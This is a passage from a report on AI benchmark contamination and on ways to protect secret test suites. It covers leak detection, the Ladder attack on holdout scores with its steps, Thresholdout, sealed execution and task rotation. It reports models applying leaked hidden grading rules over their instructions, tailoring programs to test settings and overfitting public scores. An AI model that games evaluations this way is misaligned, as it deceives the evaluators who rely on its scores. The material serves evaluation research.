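| Average score on all 20 benchmarks | 77.95 | 79.86 | 80.01 | 85.17 |
| Average with leaked items marked wrong | 76.48 | 78.55 | 75.03 | 68.55 |

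When Qin and colleagues marked every leaked item wrong, ERNIE fell from first place to last. This correction is harsh, because a model may be able to solve a leaked item without relying on memory. Their figures for GSM8K allow a rough check. ERNIE's score fell from 91.2 to 17.2 per cent when the 80.1 per cent of items that had leaked counted as wrong, so it had answered about 92 per cent of the leaked items correctly and about 86 per cent of the others (17.2 out of 19.9). If the others were new to the model, the leak raised its score by only about 5 points. But a model that has memorised four-fifths of a test set has probably seen much of the rest as well. The 16.6-point fall in the average is best treated as the part of the score in doubt, since nobody knows how much of it the leak added.

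The matching rule can suggest a leak where there was none, and it can miss a real one. All four models appeared to reproduce between 12.6 and 14.4 per cent of the WinoGrande benchmark. Its items come in pairs of sentences that differ in one word, so a model that has seen one sentence can write the other, and Qin and colleagues don't treat these matches as evidence of a leak. On HumanEval+, which has largely the same problems as HumanEval but more thorough tests, ERNIE's rate was only 6.1 per cent, probably because the reference programs differ. An owner who looked only for exact copies could wrongly conclude that a reworded test set had not leaked.

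Anyone can download these 20 benchmarks, so although the results show how thoroughly a model can learn a test that gets into its training data, they don't show how often secret suites leak.

### Grading rules that the agent never received

Terminal-Bench gives agents tasks to carry out on a computer and uses hidden tests to decide whether they succeeded. In November 2026, Joachim Schaeffer and Tilman Räuker of R40 Research published a report, not peer reviewed, on Kimi K3.1 Pro, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot. According to Qin and colleagues, Schaeffer and Räuker found that in 23.3 per cent of its attempts the model stated rules that exist only in the hidden tests, as if they were part of its instructions. Its predecessor, Kimi K3, never did. When a task file contradicted one of these rules, K3.1 Pro still applied the rule from the hidden tests.

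Qin and colleagues repeated the experiment on Terminal-Bench 4.0 with one attempt per task. An automatic judge looked for hidden rules that were neither in the instructions nor in anything the agent had read while working. It found them on 9 of 63 tasks for K3.1 Pro and 1 of 63 for K3. A gap that large would arise by chance less than 2 per cent of the time. When the researchers wrote the opening of the models' reasoning to get the models to list their instructions, the counts rose to 34 of 66 tasks for K3.1 Pro and 6 of 66 for K3.

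Some of these matches may be coincidence. One task asks for a four-part harmony in the style of a Bach chorale, and K3.1 Pro listed the four vocal ranges that the hidden tests check. Music textbooks give standard ranges for the four voices, so a model could supply similar ones without having seen the tests. Coincidence is less likely when a model follows a rule that the task contradicts.

Franzen (2026), in *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership*, describes K3.1 Pro as a post-trained version of K3. This suggests that the model learned most of the hidden rules in post-training, although K3 may already have learned a few, given its 6 of 66. The Terminal-Bench team distributes the tasks and grading software online, so the rules were hidden only from the agent during a run. The case shows how a model behaves after a leak, but a model would find it much harder to learn a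 suite this way if nobody outside the owner's organisation could download it.

### How much a leak adds to a score

Comparing scores on leaked items with scores on other items can mislead if the two groups differ in difficulty. *Keep Evaluation Fair* (Zhao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) cites a study of StarCoder-7B, a model for writing programs. Its pass rate on 108 tasks that researchers had found in its training data was 4.9 times its rate on other tasks from the same benchmark. But the leaked tasks may also be easier or more typical, which would explain part of the gap.

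*LeakScale* (Singh, 2026) avoids this problem by controlling which tasks leak. It uses 2,048 new programming tasks, each with one missing value. For example, a task might be to select all records whose value is at least X, where X is 3, 5, 7 or 9. A private list gives the right X, which can't be worked out from the task.

Singh tested two models, Mistral 7B and Gemma 4 31B, on SQL database queries and Python programs. For each combination of model and language, he trained two adapters, which are small sets of extra weights that modify a model. He trained one on the list entries for half the tasks and the other on the entries for the remaining half. Each task therefore has one result from a version of the model trained on its answer and one from a version that wasn't, so differences in difficulty between tasks cancel out.

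| Model and language | Correct without the entry | Correct with the entry | Gain (points) | Gain after rewording | Gain after restructuring |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B, SQL | 24.8% | 28.1% | 3.2 | 3.2 | 3.3 |
| Mistral 7B, Python | 24.7% | 31.9% | 7.2 | 7.5 | 2.8 |
| Gemma 4 31B, SQL | 25.0% | 35.7% | 10.7 | 10.3 | 5.6 |
| Gemma 4 31B, Python | 25.0% | 29.2% | 4.3 | 4.1 | 4.5 |

Rewording the tasks left the average gain almost unchanged, at 6.3 points. Restructuring them, by renaming the tables, columns or data fields, reduced it to about 4. These results suggest that rewording a leaked item instead of paying for a new one gives little protection as long as the answer stays the same. Changing an item so that its answer changes should help more, because a memorised answer would then be wrong. The experiment didn't test this, since all three versions of a task had the same answer.

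The size of the gains is specific to the experiment. Without the list, a model could only guess among four values, so its accuracy was 25 per cent by design. The 10.7-point gain is consistent with the model recalling about 14 per cent of the entries and guessing the rest, even though training had shown it each entry 64 times. A similar leak would raise scores less on a real benchmark where the model can already solve many tasks. If it recalled the answers to 14 per cent of the tasks but would have solved 80 per cent of those anyway, its score would rise by about 3 points. The gain could be larger if a model had memorised most of the test, as ERNIE had. Singh trained only one adapter of each kind, so the experiment doesn't show how much the gain varies between training runs.

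### OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Verified

In the audit that led it to abandon SWE-bench Verified in February 2026, OpenAI examined 138 tasks that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 runs. At least six software engineers reviewed each one. OpenAI judged 59.4 per cent of the 138 faulty. In 35.5 per cent of the 138, the tests accepted only one way of writing the solution, and in 18.8 per cent they checked for features that the description didn't mention. The remaining faulty tasks had miscellaneous problems. Because OpenAI chose tasks that a strong model often failed, the rate for all 500 tasks is probably lower.

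Faults in the tests helped to reveal the leak. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one, the tests required a parameter called "edit_only", which the description didn't explicitly ask for. The model's reasoning included this parameter and the approximate software release that introduced it. Passing such a test is evidence that the model had seen the task before, just as repeating the mistakes on a leaked answer list is evidence that a candidate had seen the list.

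OpenAI then had GPT-5 question GPT-5.2-Chat, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash Preview about every task. GPT-5 had the task description, the original programmers' fix and the tests, and could change its approach over 15 turns. Each of the three models reproduced either the original fix or exact details of the description for some tasks. Gemini 3 Flash did this when given only a task's identification number.

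An interrogator that knows the answer can give it away, so a second AI judge checked the strongest cases for this. The audit shows that all three models had seen some of the benchmark, but the post doesn't report how many tasks each had memorised or how much this raised their scores. The same method found rarer and milder cases of memorisation on SWE-bench Pro, where no model reproduced a complete fix word for word.

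### Membership inference, marker strings and fresh tasks

Questioning a model can prove that it has seen a test item, but a model that doesn't repeat the item may still have learned from it. Membership inference uses a model's behaviour to estimate whether a text was in its training data. A simple version measures perplexity, which is low when a text is predictable to the model. Zhao and colleagues report that a perplexity detector for programming benchmarks was right only 40 to 50 per cent of the time, no better than chance. Common code is predictable even to a model that hasn't seen the particular program.

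Their own method starts by training a stand-in model on half of a benchmark. Because the researchers know which items were in its training data, they can train a classifier to recognise signs of leaked items, such as programs that pass the tests or closely match the reference solution. They then apply the classifier to the suspect model. It identified more than 65 per cent of the 108 leaked tasks in StarCoder-7B's training data, so it may have missed as many as a third. Most of the models in the study were much smaller than commercial ones, and Singh notes that post-training can obscure the signals that membership inference relies on. Checking a commercial model this way would also expose a secret suite to its developer again.

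Singh cites a method that Oren and colleagues published in 2024, which uses the order of test items to detect memorisation. A model that has memorised a test file should assign a higher probability to the original order than to a shuffled one, and the tester can calculate the risk of a false alarm exactly. The method would probably fail if the developer had shuffled the items before training.

Dates can also reveal a leak. *PROBE* (2026) compares the bugs that coding agents find with those that a program's maintainers fixed. To check for contamination, it sorts the fixed bugs by date and looks at whether the agents found mostly the earlier or the later ones. An agent that did well on bugs fixed before its training data ended and badly on later ones may have remembered the fixes. The comparison works only if the training data ended partway through the period that the bugs cover, because otherwise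 the agent could have seen either all the fixes or none of them.

Marker strings can help keep test questions out of training data and detect when they have gotten in. The owner puts a long random string in every test file, and developers exclude any document that contains it from their training data. If a model can complete the string, it was almost certainly trained on a file that contained it. The exclusion works only if developers apply the filter and anyone who copies a question also copies the marker. Markers don't help when the solutions are in the public history of the original software, as with SWE-bench Verified, because those files never contained the marker.

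Reworded questions can also evade filters that look for matching text. Angulo and colleagues cite an experiment in which training on rephrased test items raised a 13-billion-parameter model's score to GPT-4's level. The owner of a secret suite could include a marker in each prompt so that the developer's software can remove the conversation from its logs, but the developer would then also know which conversations are tests.

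The most direct check is to test models on fresh tasks. MaxxBench, by Gavin Lo and Justin Lo, changes the requirements or starting code of 89 tasks from the programming benchmark DeepSWE. When Qin and colleagues tested models on both versions, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash's pass rate fell from 75.8 to 62.5 per cent, and Kimi K3.1 Pro's from 83.8 to 68.0 per cent. Memory of the original tasks could explain these falls, but the altered tasks may simply be harder.

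An older model can help separate these explanations if it finished training before the original tasks appeared. If its score falls by 10 points on the new versions and a newer model's score falls by 16, the new versions are probably harder, and only the extra 6 points suggest a leak. This comparison needs many tasks. With 100 old and 100 new tasks and a pass rate of about 70 per cent, the gap between a single model's old and new scores has a standard error of 6.5 points, so a leak that added 10 points could easily go unnoticed.

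## Protecting a secret AI test suite: limits on scoring, sealed execution and rotation

The owner of a suite with only a few hundred tasks often can't tell a leak from an unusually good model, so preventing leaks is more useful than trying to detect them. Keeping the tasks private doesn't fully prevent leaks, because every score reveals some information about the tasks. *Revisiting the Task of Building Damage Assessment by Satellite Imaging* (2026) describes repeated scoring on one fixed test set as a slow leak.

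### How a developer can fit tasks it has never seen

Suppose a suite has 200 tasks and a developer builds ten variants of a model, each with a true pass rate of 40 per cent. Each score has a standard error of about 3.5 points, so the best of the ten will score about 45 per cent on average, and the best of 100 would score about 49 per cent. If the developer publishes only the best result, the model looks better than it is, even though nobody has seen the tasks. The gain is smaller in practice because variants of one model tend to fail the same tasks.

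Companies have been able to select scores this way on Chatbot Arena, a public ranking based on users' votes between answers from two anonymous models. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) found in *The Leaderboard Illusion* that the site let a few companies test many variants privately and publish only the best. Meta tested 27 before releasing Llama 4. The paper recommends publishing every score permanently and limiting each company to perhaps three variants at a time. It discloses that several of its authors work for Cohere, which competes on the same ranking. Chatbot Arena has no hidden set of tasks, but a developer could select scores in the same way on any secret suite whose owner lets developers choose which scores to publish.

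A developer who learns from each score can do better than pick the luckiest variant. Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, describe an attack on a test with yes/no answers:

1. The attacker submits many lists of random answers and notes their scores.
2. The attacker discards every list that scored below 50 per cent.
3. For each question, the attacker submits the answer that most of the remaining lists gave.

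The remaining lists match the hidden answers slightly more often than chance, and the majority vote combines these small advantages. The final list can score well above 50 per cent on the hidden test, but it is no better than guessing on any other questions. The attacker's gain grows roughly with √(k/n), where k is the number of submissions and n is the number of questions.

### Giving less feedback

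In machine learning, a holdout set is test data kept apart from the training data. Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015), in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, show how reuse spoils one. They generated 10,000 training examples and 10,000 holdout examples, each with 10,000 random attributes and a random yes/no label, so no method could predict the labels with more than 50 per cent accuracy. A simulated analyst picked 500 attributes that seemed linked to the label in both sets and combined them into a predictor. The predictor scored over 63 per cent on the holdout set because the analyst had used that set to choose the attributes.

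Their remedy, Thresholdout, is a program that stands between the analyst and the holdout set:

1. It compares a model's score on the training data with its score on the holdout set.
2. If the two are close, it returns the training score, so the analyst learns only that they roughly agree.
3. If they differ by more than a threshold, it returns the holdout score with some random noise and deducts one from a fixed budget.
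4. When the budget runs out, it stops answering.

The size of the holdout set that guarantees accurate answers is, up to a constant,

n ≈ (ln(m/β) / τ²) × min(B, √(B × ln(ln(m/β)/τ)))

Here m is the number of questions the analyst asks, B the budget, τ the largest acceptable error and β the acceptable chance of exceeding it. Because m appears only inside logarithms, the holdout set can be used to answer a huge number of questions. At β = 0.05, going from 1,000 questions to a million raises ln(m/β) only from about 10 to 17. Overfitting uses up the budget, and a larger budget requires much more holdout data.

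AI test suites are too small for this guarantee. With the constants in the proof, it would take about 4 million tasks to answer ten questions to within 5 points with 95 per cent confidence and a budget of one. Dwork and colleagues don't intend those constants for direct use, and looser settings prevented overfitting in their experiment. But that experiment had 10,000 holdout examples, while FrontierMath Tier 4 has 41 private problems.

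Blum and Hardt's simpler remedy, the Ladder, gives a participant a new score only if it beats their previous best by a set margin, and otherwise repeats the old one. With a margin of 5 points, a participant can see at most about 20 improvements between 0 and 100 per cent, however many versions they submit. A second version of the Ladder has no preset margin and requires an improvement of more than one standard error.

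The table compares how errors grow under plain score reporting and under the Ladder. The last column gives a lower limit on the error of any method. The formulas omit constants, so the values are useful only for comparison.

| Size of test and number of submissions | Plain reporting, √(k/n) | Ladder, (ln k / n)^(1/3) | Lower limit, √(ln k / n) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4,000 questions, 1,000 submissions | 0.50 | 0.12 | 0.04 |
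| 200 questions, 10 submissions | 0.22 | 0.23 | 0.11 |

The Ladder helps a great deal when a test has thousands of questions and many submissions, but it has no clear benefit for a small suite that a developer has taken ten times. *Reducing overfitting in challenge-based competitions* (2016) reports a weakness in the Ladder that causes severe overfitting on small tests. A participant with several accounts can also get around the limit. According to *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015), the number of test questions needed for a given accuracy grows in proportion to the number of accounts.

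An owner can go further and tell the developer only whether a model passed. An exact score on 200 tasks has 201 possible values and can reveal up to about 7.7 bits, while a pass or fail reveals at most one. *Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?* (2026) proposes pass-or-fail reporting for AI agents that repeatedly modify themselves and test the result on the same benchmark. Its method divides a fixed allowance for error among all possible sequences of decisions.

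If a suite has 200 tasks and the owner accepts a 5 per cent risk of passing a model that is below the pass mark, a standard worst-case bound requires a score about 9 points above the mark on a single test. If the developer can make ten attempts and adjust its model after each decision, every attempt requires a score about 16 points above the mark. A regulator could accept that if it only needs to know whether a model is clearly over a threshold, but the method would miss small improvements. The owner can still record the exact scores for its own use.

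### How much overfitting occurs in practice

These bounds assume a developer who does everything possible to exploit the feedback. Results from Kaggle, a website that hosts machine-learning competitions, suggest that most don't. Kaggle shows competitors their scores on one part of the test data during a competition and uses another part to decide the winners. *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues, 2019) compared the two scores in 120 competitions, each with at least 1,000 submissions and one with more than 35,000. Any overfitting among the best entries typically amounted to less than 1 percentage point of accuracy.

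Of the 34 competitions scored by simple accuracy, five had noticeably higher public scores than private ones. One had split its data so that the two parts differed. Three had a public or private test set of between 90 and 209 examples, and the data in the fifth came from only seven people. Roelofs and colleagues suggest 10,000 examples as a reasonable minimum to protect against overfitting. Their evidence is therefore reassuring about large test sets but provides little information about a suite of 200 tasks.

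Blum and Hardt suggest that the effect may be small because competitors behave as if the Ladder were in place when they use the score only to check whether a new version is clearly better than the last. *Kaggle Chronicles* (2025) says that competitors can easily overfit the public ranking. But it illustrates this partly with the competitions that had the largest gaps, so it doesn't contradict the finding that such gaps are uncommon.

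AI systems that search for better programs can make far more attempts than people and pursue any change that raises the score. *What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?* (2026) re-scored 30 runs of four such systems on private tests from AtCoder, a programming-contest site. Two of the systems had overfitted on at least 30 per cent of their problems, meaning that the public score rose while the private one fell. The systems averaged only seven or eight runs each, so 30 per cent is just two or three problems. On one problem, one system gained 1,606 rating points on the private tests and another lost 1,610.

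*Gaming Without an Attacker* (2026) reports that leading language models tailored programs to a test's particular settings without being asked to cheat. The paper compares this to the exposure of items in adaptive exams. *AIRA_2* (2026) cites an earlier study in which AI research agents would have won medals 9 to 13 percentage points more often if they had chosen their final entry by its score on the real test instead of on their own validation data. Overfitting doesn't account for the whole gap, since anyone would win more often by seeing the final marks before choosing.

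Developers can also correct their reported results for the bias that comes from picking the best-scoring version. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation*, propose fixing a shortlist of versions, choosing the best on one part of the test and reporting its score on another part, then repeating this with many different splits. This removes the bias from choosing within the shortlist, but the developer may already have tuned the shortlisted versions to the same tasks.

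### Sealed execution

Limits on scoring don't protect a test suite if the developer can read the tasks, as it can when an evaluator sends them through the developer's API. Offline runs like ARC Prize's avoid this, but they require the model's weights, which developers of leading models rarely want to hand over.

Secure hardware could protect both sides. Some processors can run a program in an encrypted area of memory that even the owner of the computer can't read. An evaluation would work like this:

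1. The developer and the evaluator agree on a program that runs the model on the tasks, marks the answers and outputs only permitted results.
2. The processor loads the program and signs a hash of it, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters a single character.
3. Each side checks that the hash matches the agreed program. The developer then sends the encrypted model and the evaluator sends the encrypted tasks.
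4. The program decrypts both inside the protected area, runs the test, releases the results and erases everything else.

Sealed execution hides the tasks from the developer and the model from the evaluator. But both have to trust the manufacturer of the chip that runs the test, and researchers have found ways to extract secrets from some of these chips. A large model also needs many processors, all of which must be protected. If an agent needs internet access, it could send the tasks out.

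Sealing the run also makes it harder to review. Evaluators need transcripts to find out whether an agent cheated or a task was faulty, but a transcript may contain reasoning that the developer wants to keep private. The program could give the transcript to an independent reviewer instead. Even a perfectly sealed run has to release a score, so the limits on feedback remain necessary.

Wohnig and colleagues use "sealed execution" for a weaker arrangement in which every model runs in the same monitored software environment and the system keeps logs that nobody can alter unnoticed. Their prototype, PeerBench, instead sends tests to models on their developers' servers, so it relies on retiring tests to limit the effect of leaks.

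### Committing to tasks before revealing them

If nobody outside can see a suite, its owner could replace awkward tasks or change an answer after seeing the results. PeerBench addresses this with a method called commit and reveal. Before testing begins, a contributor commits to the hash of the tasks and the scoring program. When the tasks are retired, PeerBench publishes them with the models' answers and the scores. Anyone can then recompute the hash to check that the tasks and scoring program haven't changed.

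The owner should hash each task separately, so that it can reveal one without the others, and add a long random string to each file before hashing it. Without that string, an outsider could guess a short answer, hash the guess and see whether the hashes match.

PeerBench also shows reviewers a small random sample of the tests still in use, as images so that they can't copy the text. It picks the sample using a public source of randomness, so contributors can't know in advance which tests reviewers will see. If an owner has secretly changed 10 of 200 tests and has to reveal 20 at random, the chance that at least one changed test is among them is about 66 per cent. In this example, the check also exposes a tenth of the suite to reviewers, who could photograph the images.

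A matching hash shows that the tasks haven't changed since the commitment, but not that they were good tasks or that nobody saw them before then. An owner could also commit to several versions of a suite and reveal only the most convenient one, so it should publish a single commitment on a fixed date.

Wohnig and colleagues argue that the fairest scores come from tests written before the models exist, given to every model at the same time and never reused, much like a fixed-date exam with single-use forms. They call this ideal extremely demanding, and PeerBench's prototype instead prioritizes scoring new models immediately. A new model's first score may therefore benefit from tasks its developer received when testing an earlier model. Wohnig and colleagues expect this effect to fade as those tasks are retired.

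### Publishing results for each task

*AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026) argues that evaluators should publish each item, each model's response and each mark, along with the overall scores. Its archive, OpenEval, holds more than 10.7 million responses from 444 models to over 160,000 items. One analysis covered 1,000 questions meant to test simple deduction, such as working out which animal a character fears. The questions fell into three groups according to which models answered them correctly, and these groups largely matched the right answers, such as "wolf" or "sheep". Some models may therefore have scored well because they favoured a particular animal, which an overall score couldn't have revealed.

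This kind of release would probably have exposed FrontierMath's faulty problems sooner, but publishing results for live tasks gives developers much more information they can use to raise their scores. On a test with 200 yes/no questions, a developer that learns which answers were wrong can correct them all after one attempt, while a developer that sees only the overall score would need up to 200 attempts if it changed one answer at a time.

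The paper responds that owners could hold back some items, give access only to verified researchers or publish after an embargo. For a secret suite, the best compromise is probably to publish full results for retired tasks and let independent auditors see the live ones. This works only if the owner retires tasks regularly, because otherwise there would be no full results to publish.

### Rotation: an illustrative example

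An owner can slow leaks by using only part of the suite in each evaluation, but must then decide when to replace the used tasks. In an invented example, a suite has 200 tasks and has been through 10 evaluations, each with a 10 per cent chance of leaking all the tasks it used. A new model can solve 40 per cent of the tasks without a leak, and it always solves a leaked task.

If each evaluation draws 40 of the 200 tasks at random, any given task has a 20 per cent chance of appearing and a 2 per cent chance of leaking each time. By the same reasoning as for recovering an exam's item pool, the share compromised after ten evaluations is 1 − 0.98¹⁰, or about 18 per cent. If each evaluation uses all 200 tasks, the share is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65 per cent. The new model's expected score is 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.18, or about 51 per cent, with random draws and about 79 per cent with the full set.

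The 79 per cent is an average of two very different outcomes. If an evaluation uses the whole suite, one leak compromises everything.

| Number of leaks in ten evaluations | Chance | Expected score, 40 tasks drawn each time | Score, all 200 used each time |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35% | 40% | 40% |
| One | 39% | 52% | 100% |
| Two | 19% | 62% | 100% |
| Three or more | 7% | 69% or higher | 100% |

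Drawing only a subset of the questions for each run reduces the damage from a leak but makes the leak harder to notice. A rise from 40 to 52 per cent could look like real progress, whereas a sudden perfect score would alert the owner.

Using fewer tasks makes the score less precise. The standard error is about 7.7 points with 40 tasks and 3.5 points with 200. Choosing tasks by their statistical properties could recover some of that precision. Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, calibrated eight safety benchmarks on up to 192 models. About ten adaptively chosen items were enough to estimate a model's full score on several of them.

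Few secret suites could do the same, because calibration requires sending every task to many models. Even with up to 192 models, the estimates were unstable. When the researchers split the models into two halves and fitted each separately, the 25 items on one benchmark that were most discriminating in one half kept only 28 per cent of that discrimination in the other. A statistical correction raised this to 68 per cent. Adaptive selection would also keep choosing the same few tasks, as it does in exams.

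### When to retire a task

The leak chance in the example is a guess, and the results depend heavily on it.

| Chance that an evaluation leaks its tasks | Share compromised after ten evaluations, 40 drawn | Expected score | Share compromised, all 200 used | Expected score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 4% | 42% | 18% | 51% |
| 5% | 10% | 46% | 40% | 64% |
| 10% | 18% | 51% | 65% | 79% |
| 25% | 40% | 64% | 94% | 97% |
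| 50% | 65% | 79% | Nearly 100% | Nearly 100% |

Suppose the owner wants leaks to add no more than 5 points to the expected score. If the model solves 40 per cent of unleaked tasks and every leaked one, a leak adds 60 points to the expected score on a task, so no more than 5/60, or 8.3 per cent, of the suite may be leaked. The number of earlier evaluations the owner can allow is roughly that share divided by the chance of a leak per evaluation and by the fraction of the suite each evaluation uses. With a 10 per cent leak chance and 40 of the suite's 200 tasks used each time, this is 0.083 / (0.1 × 0.2), or about four. The owner can therefore run five evaluations before replacing every task used in them.

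| Leak chance | Evaluations before replacement | Tasks shown by then, on average | New tasks per evaluation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 22 | 199 | 9 |
| 5% | 9 | 173 | 19 |
| 10% | 5 | 134 | 27 |
| 25% | 2 | 72 | 36 |
| 50% | 1 | 40 | 40 |

Using each task only once would take 40 new tasks per evaluation. Reuse avoids the need for most of them if leaks are rare, a third if the chance of a leak is 10 per cent, and almost none if it is 25 per cent or more. An owner that can't show that leaks are rare might as well use each task once.

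The saving matters because agent tasks are expensive to make. Each one needs a working software environment, a reliable grader and a check that the task can be solved. At an assumed $2,000 per task, using each task only once would cost $80,000 per evaluation, compared with about $54,000 under the five-evaluation schedule.

The assumption that a model always solves a leaked task is pessimistic. In the LeakScale experiment, a model trained on a list of answers recalled only about 14 per cent of them. At that rate, ten evaluations of 40 tasks would raise the expected score only from 40 to about 41.5 per cent. But *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* found that some base models can reproduce complete test questions with their reference answers. A developer can carry that memorized material into every later version. The paper adds that other researchers can't assume public base models are free of leaked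 test material, so one leak can spread to models whose developers never received the test.

There are few enough AI developers that the owner of a test suite can record which tasks each one has received. If an evaluation runs on a developer's own servers, the owner can assume the developer now has those tasks and never send them to it again. With 200 tasks and 40 per evaluation, each developer could take the test five times without seeing a task twice, and the owner could reuse the tasks with other developers. This is a less strict version of SEAL's rule of one turn per developer. It fails if developers share tasks or if a contractor works for several of them, so the owner still needs a retirement date for the whole suite.

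Some owners could avoid much of the cost by having software generate new tasks. *Power Systems Agent Benchmark* (2026) covers 41 families of electrical engineering problems and creates new cases in each from a private random number. The three agents it tested scored at least as high on the new cases as on the public ones, which gave no sign of contamination, but the best agents were already so close to the maximum score that a leak could have raised their public scores only slightly. *How Much Do Large Language Model Cheat on Evaluation?* (2025) instead builds a new private test for each release from scientific papers, with tasks such as filling in missing text or putting passages in order.

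Generated tasks work well for problems that software can both vary and mark. If the cases differ only in their numbers, a developer can train a model on the general method, as ARC Prize suspected with its grid puzzles. Generating cases from a private random number keeps each one secret, but anyone who has seen a few knows what kind of problem to expect.
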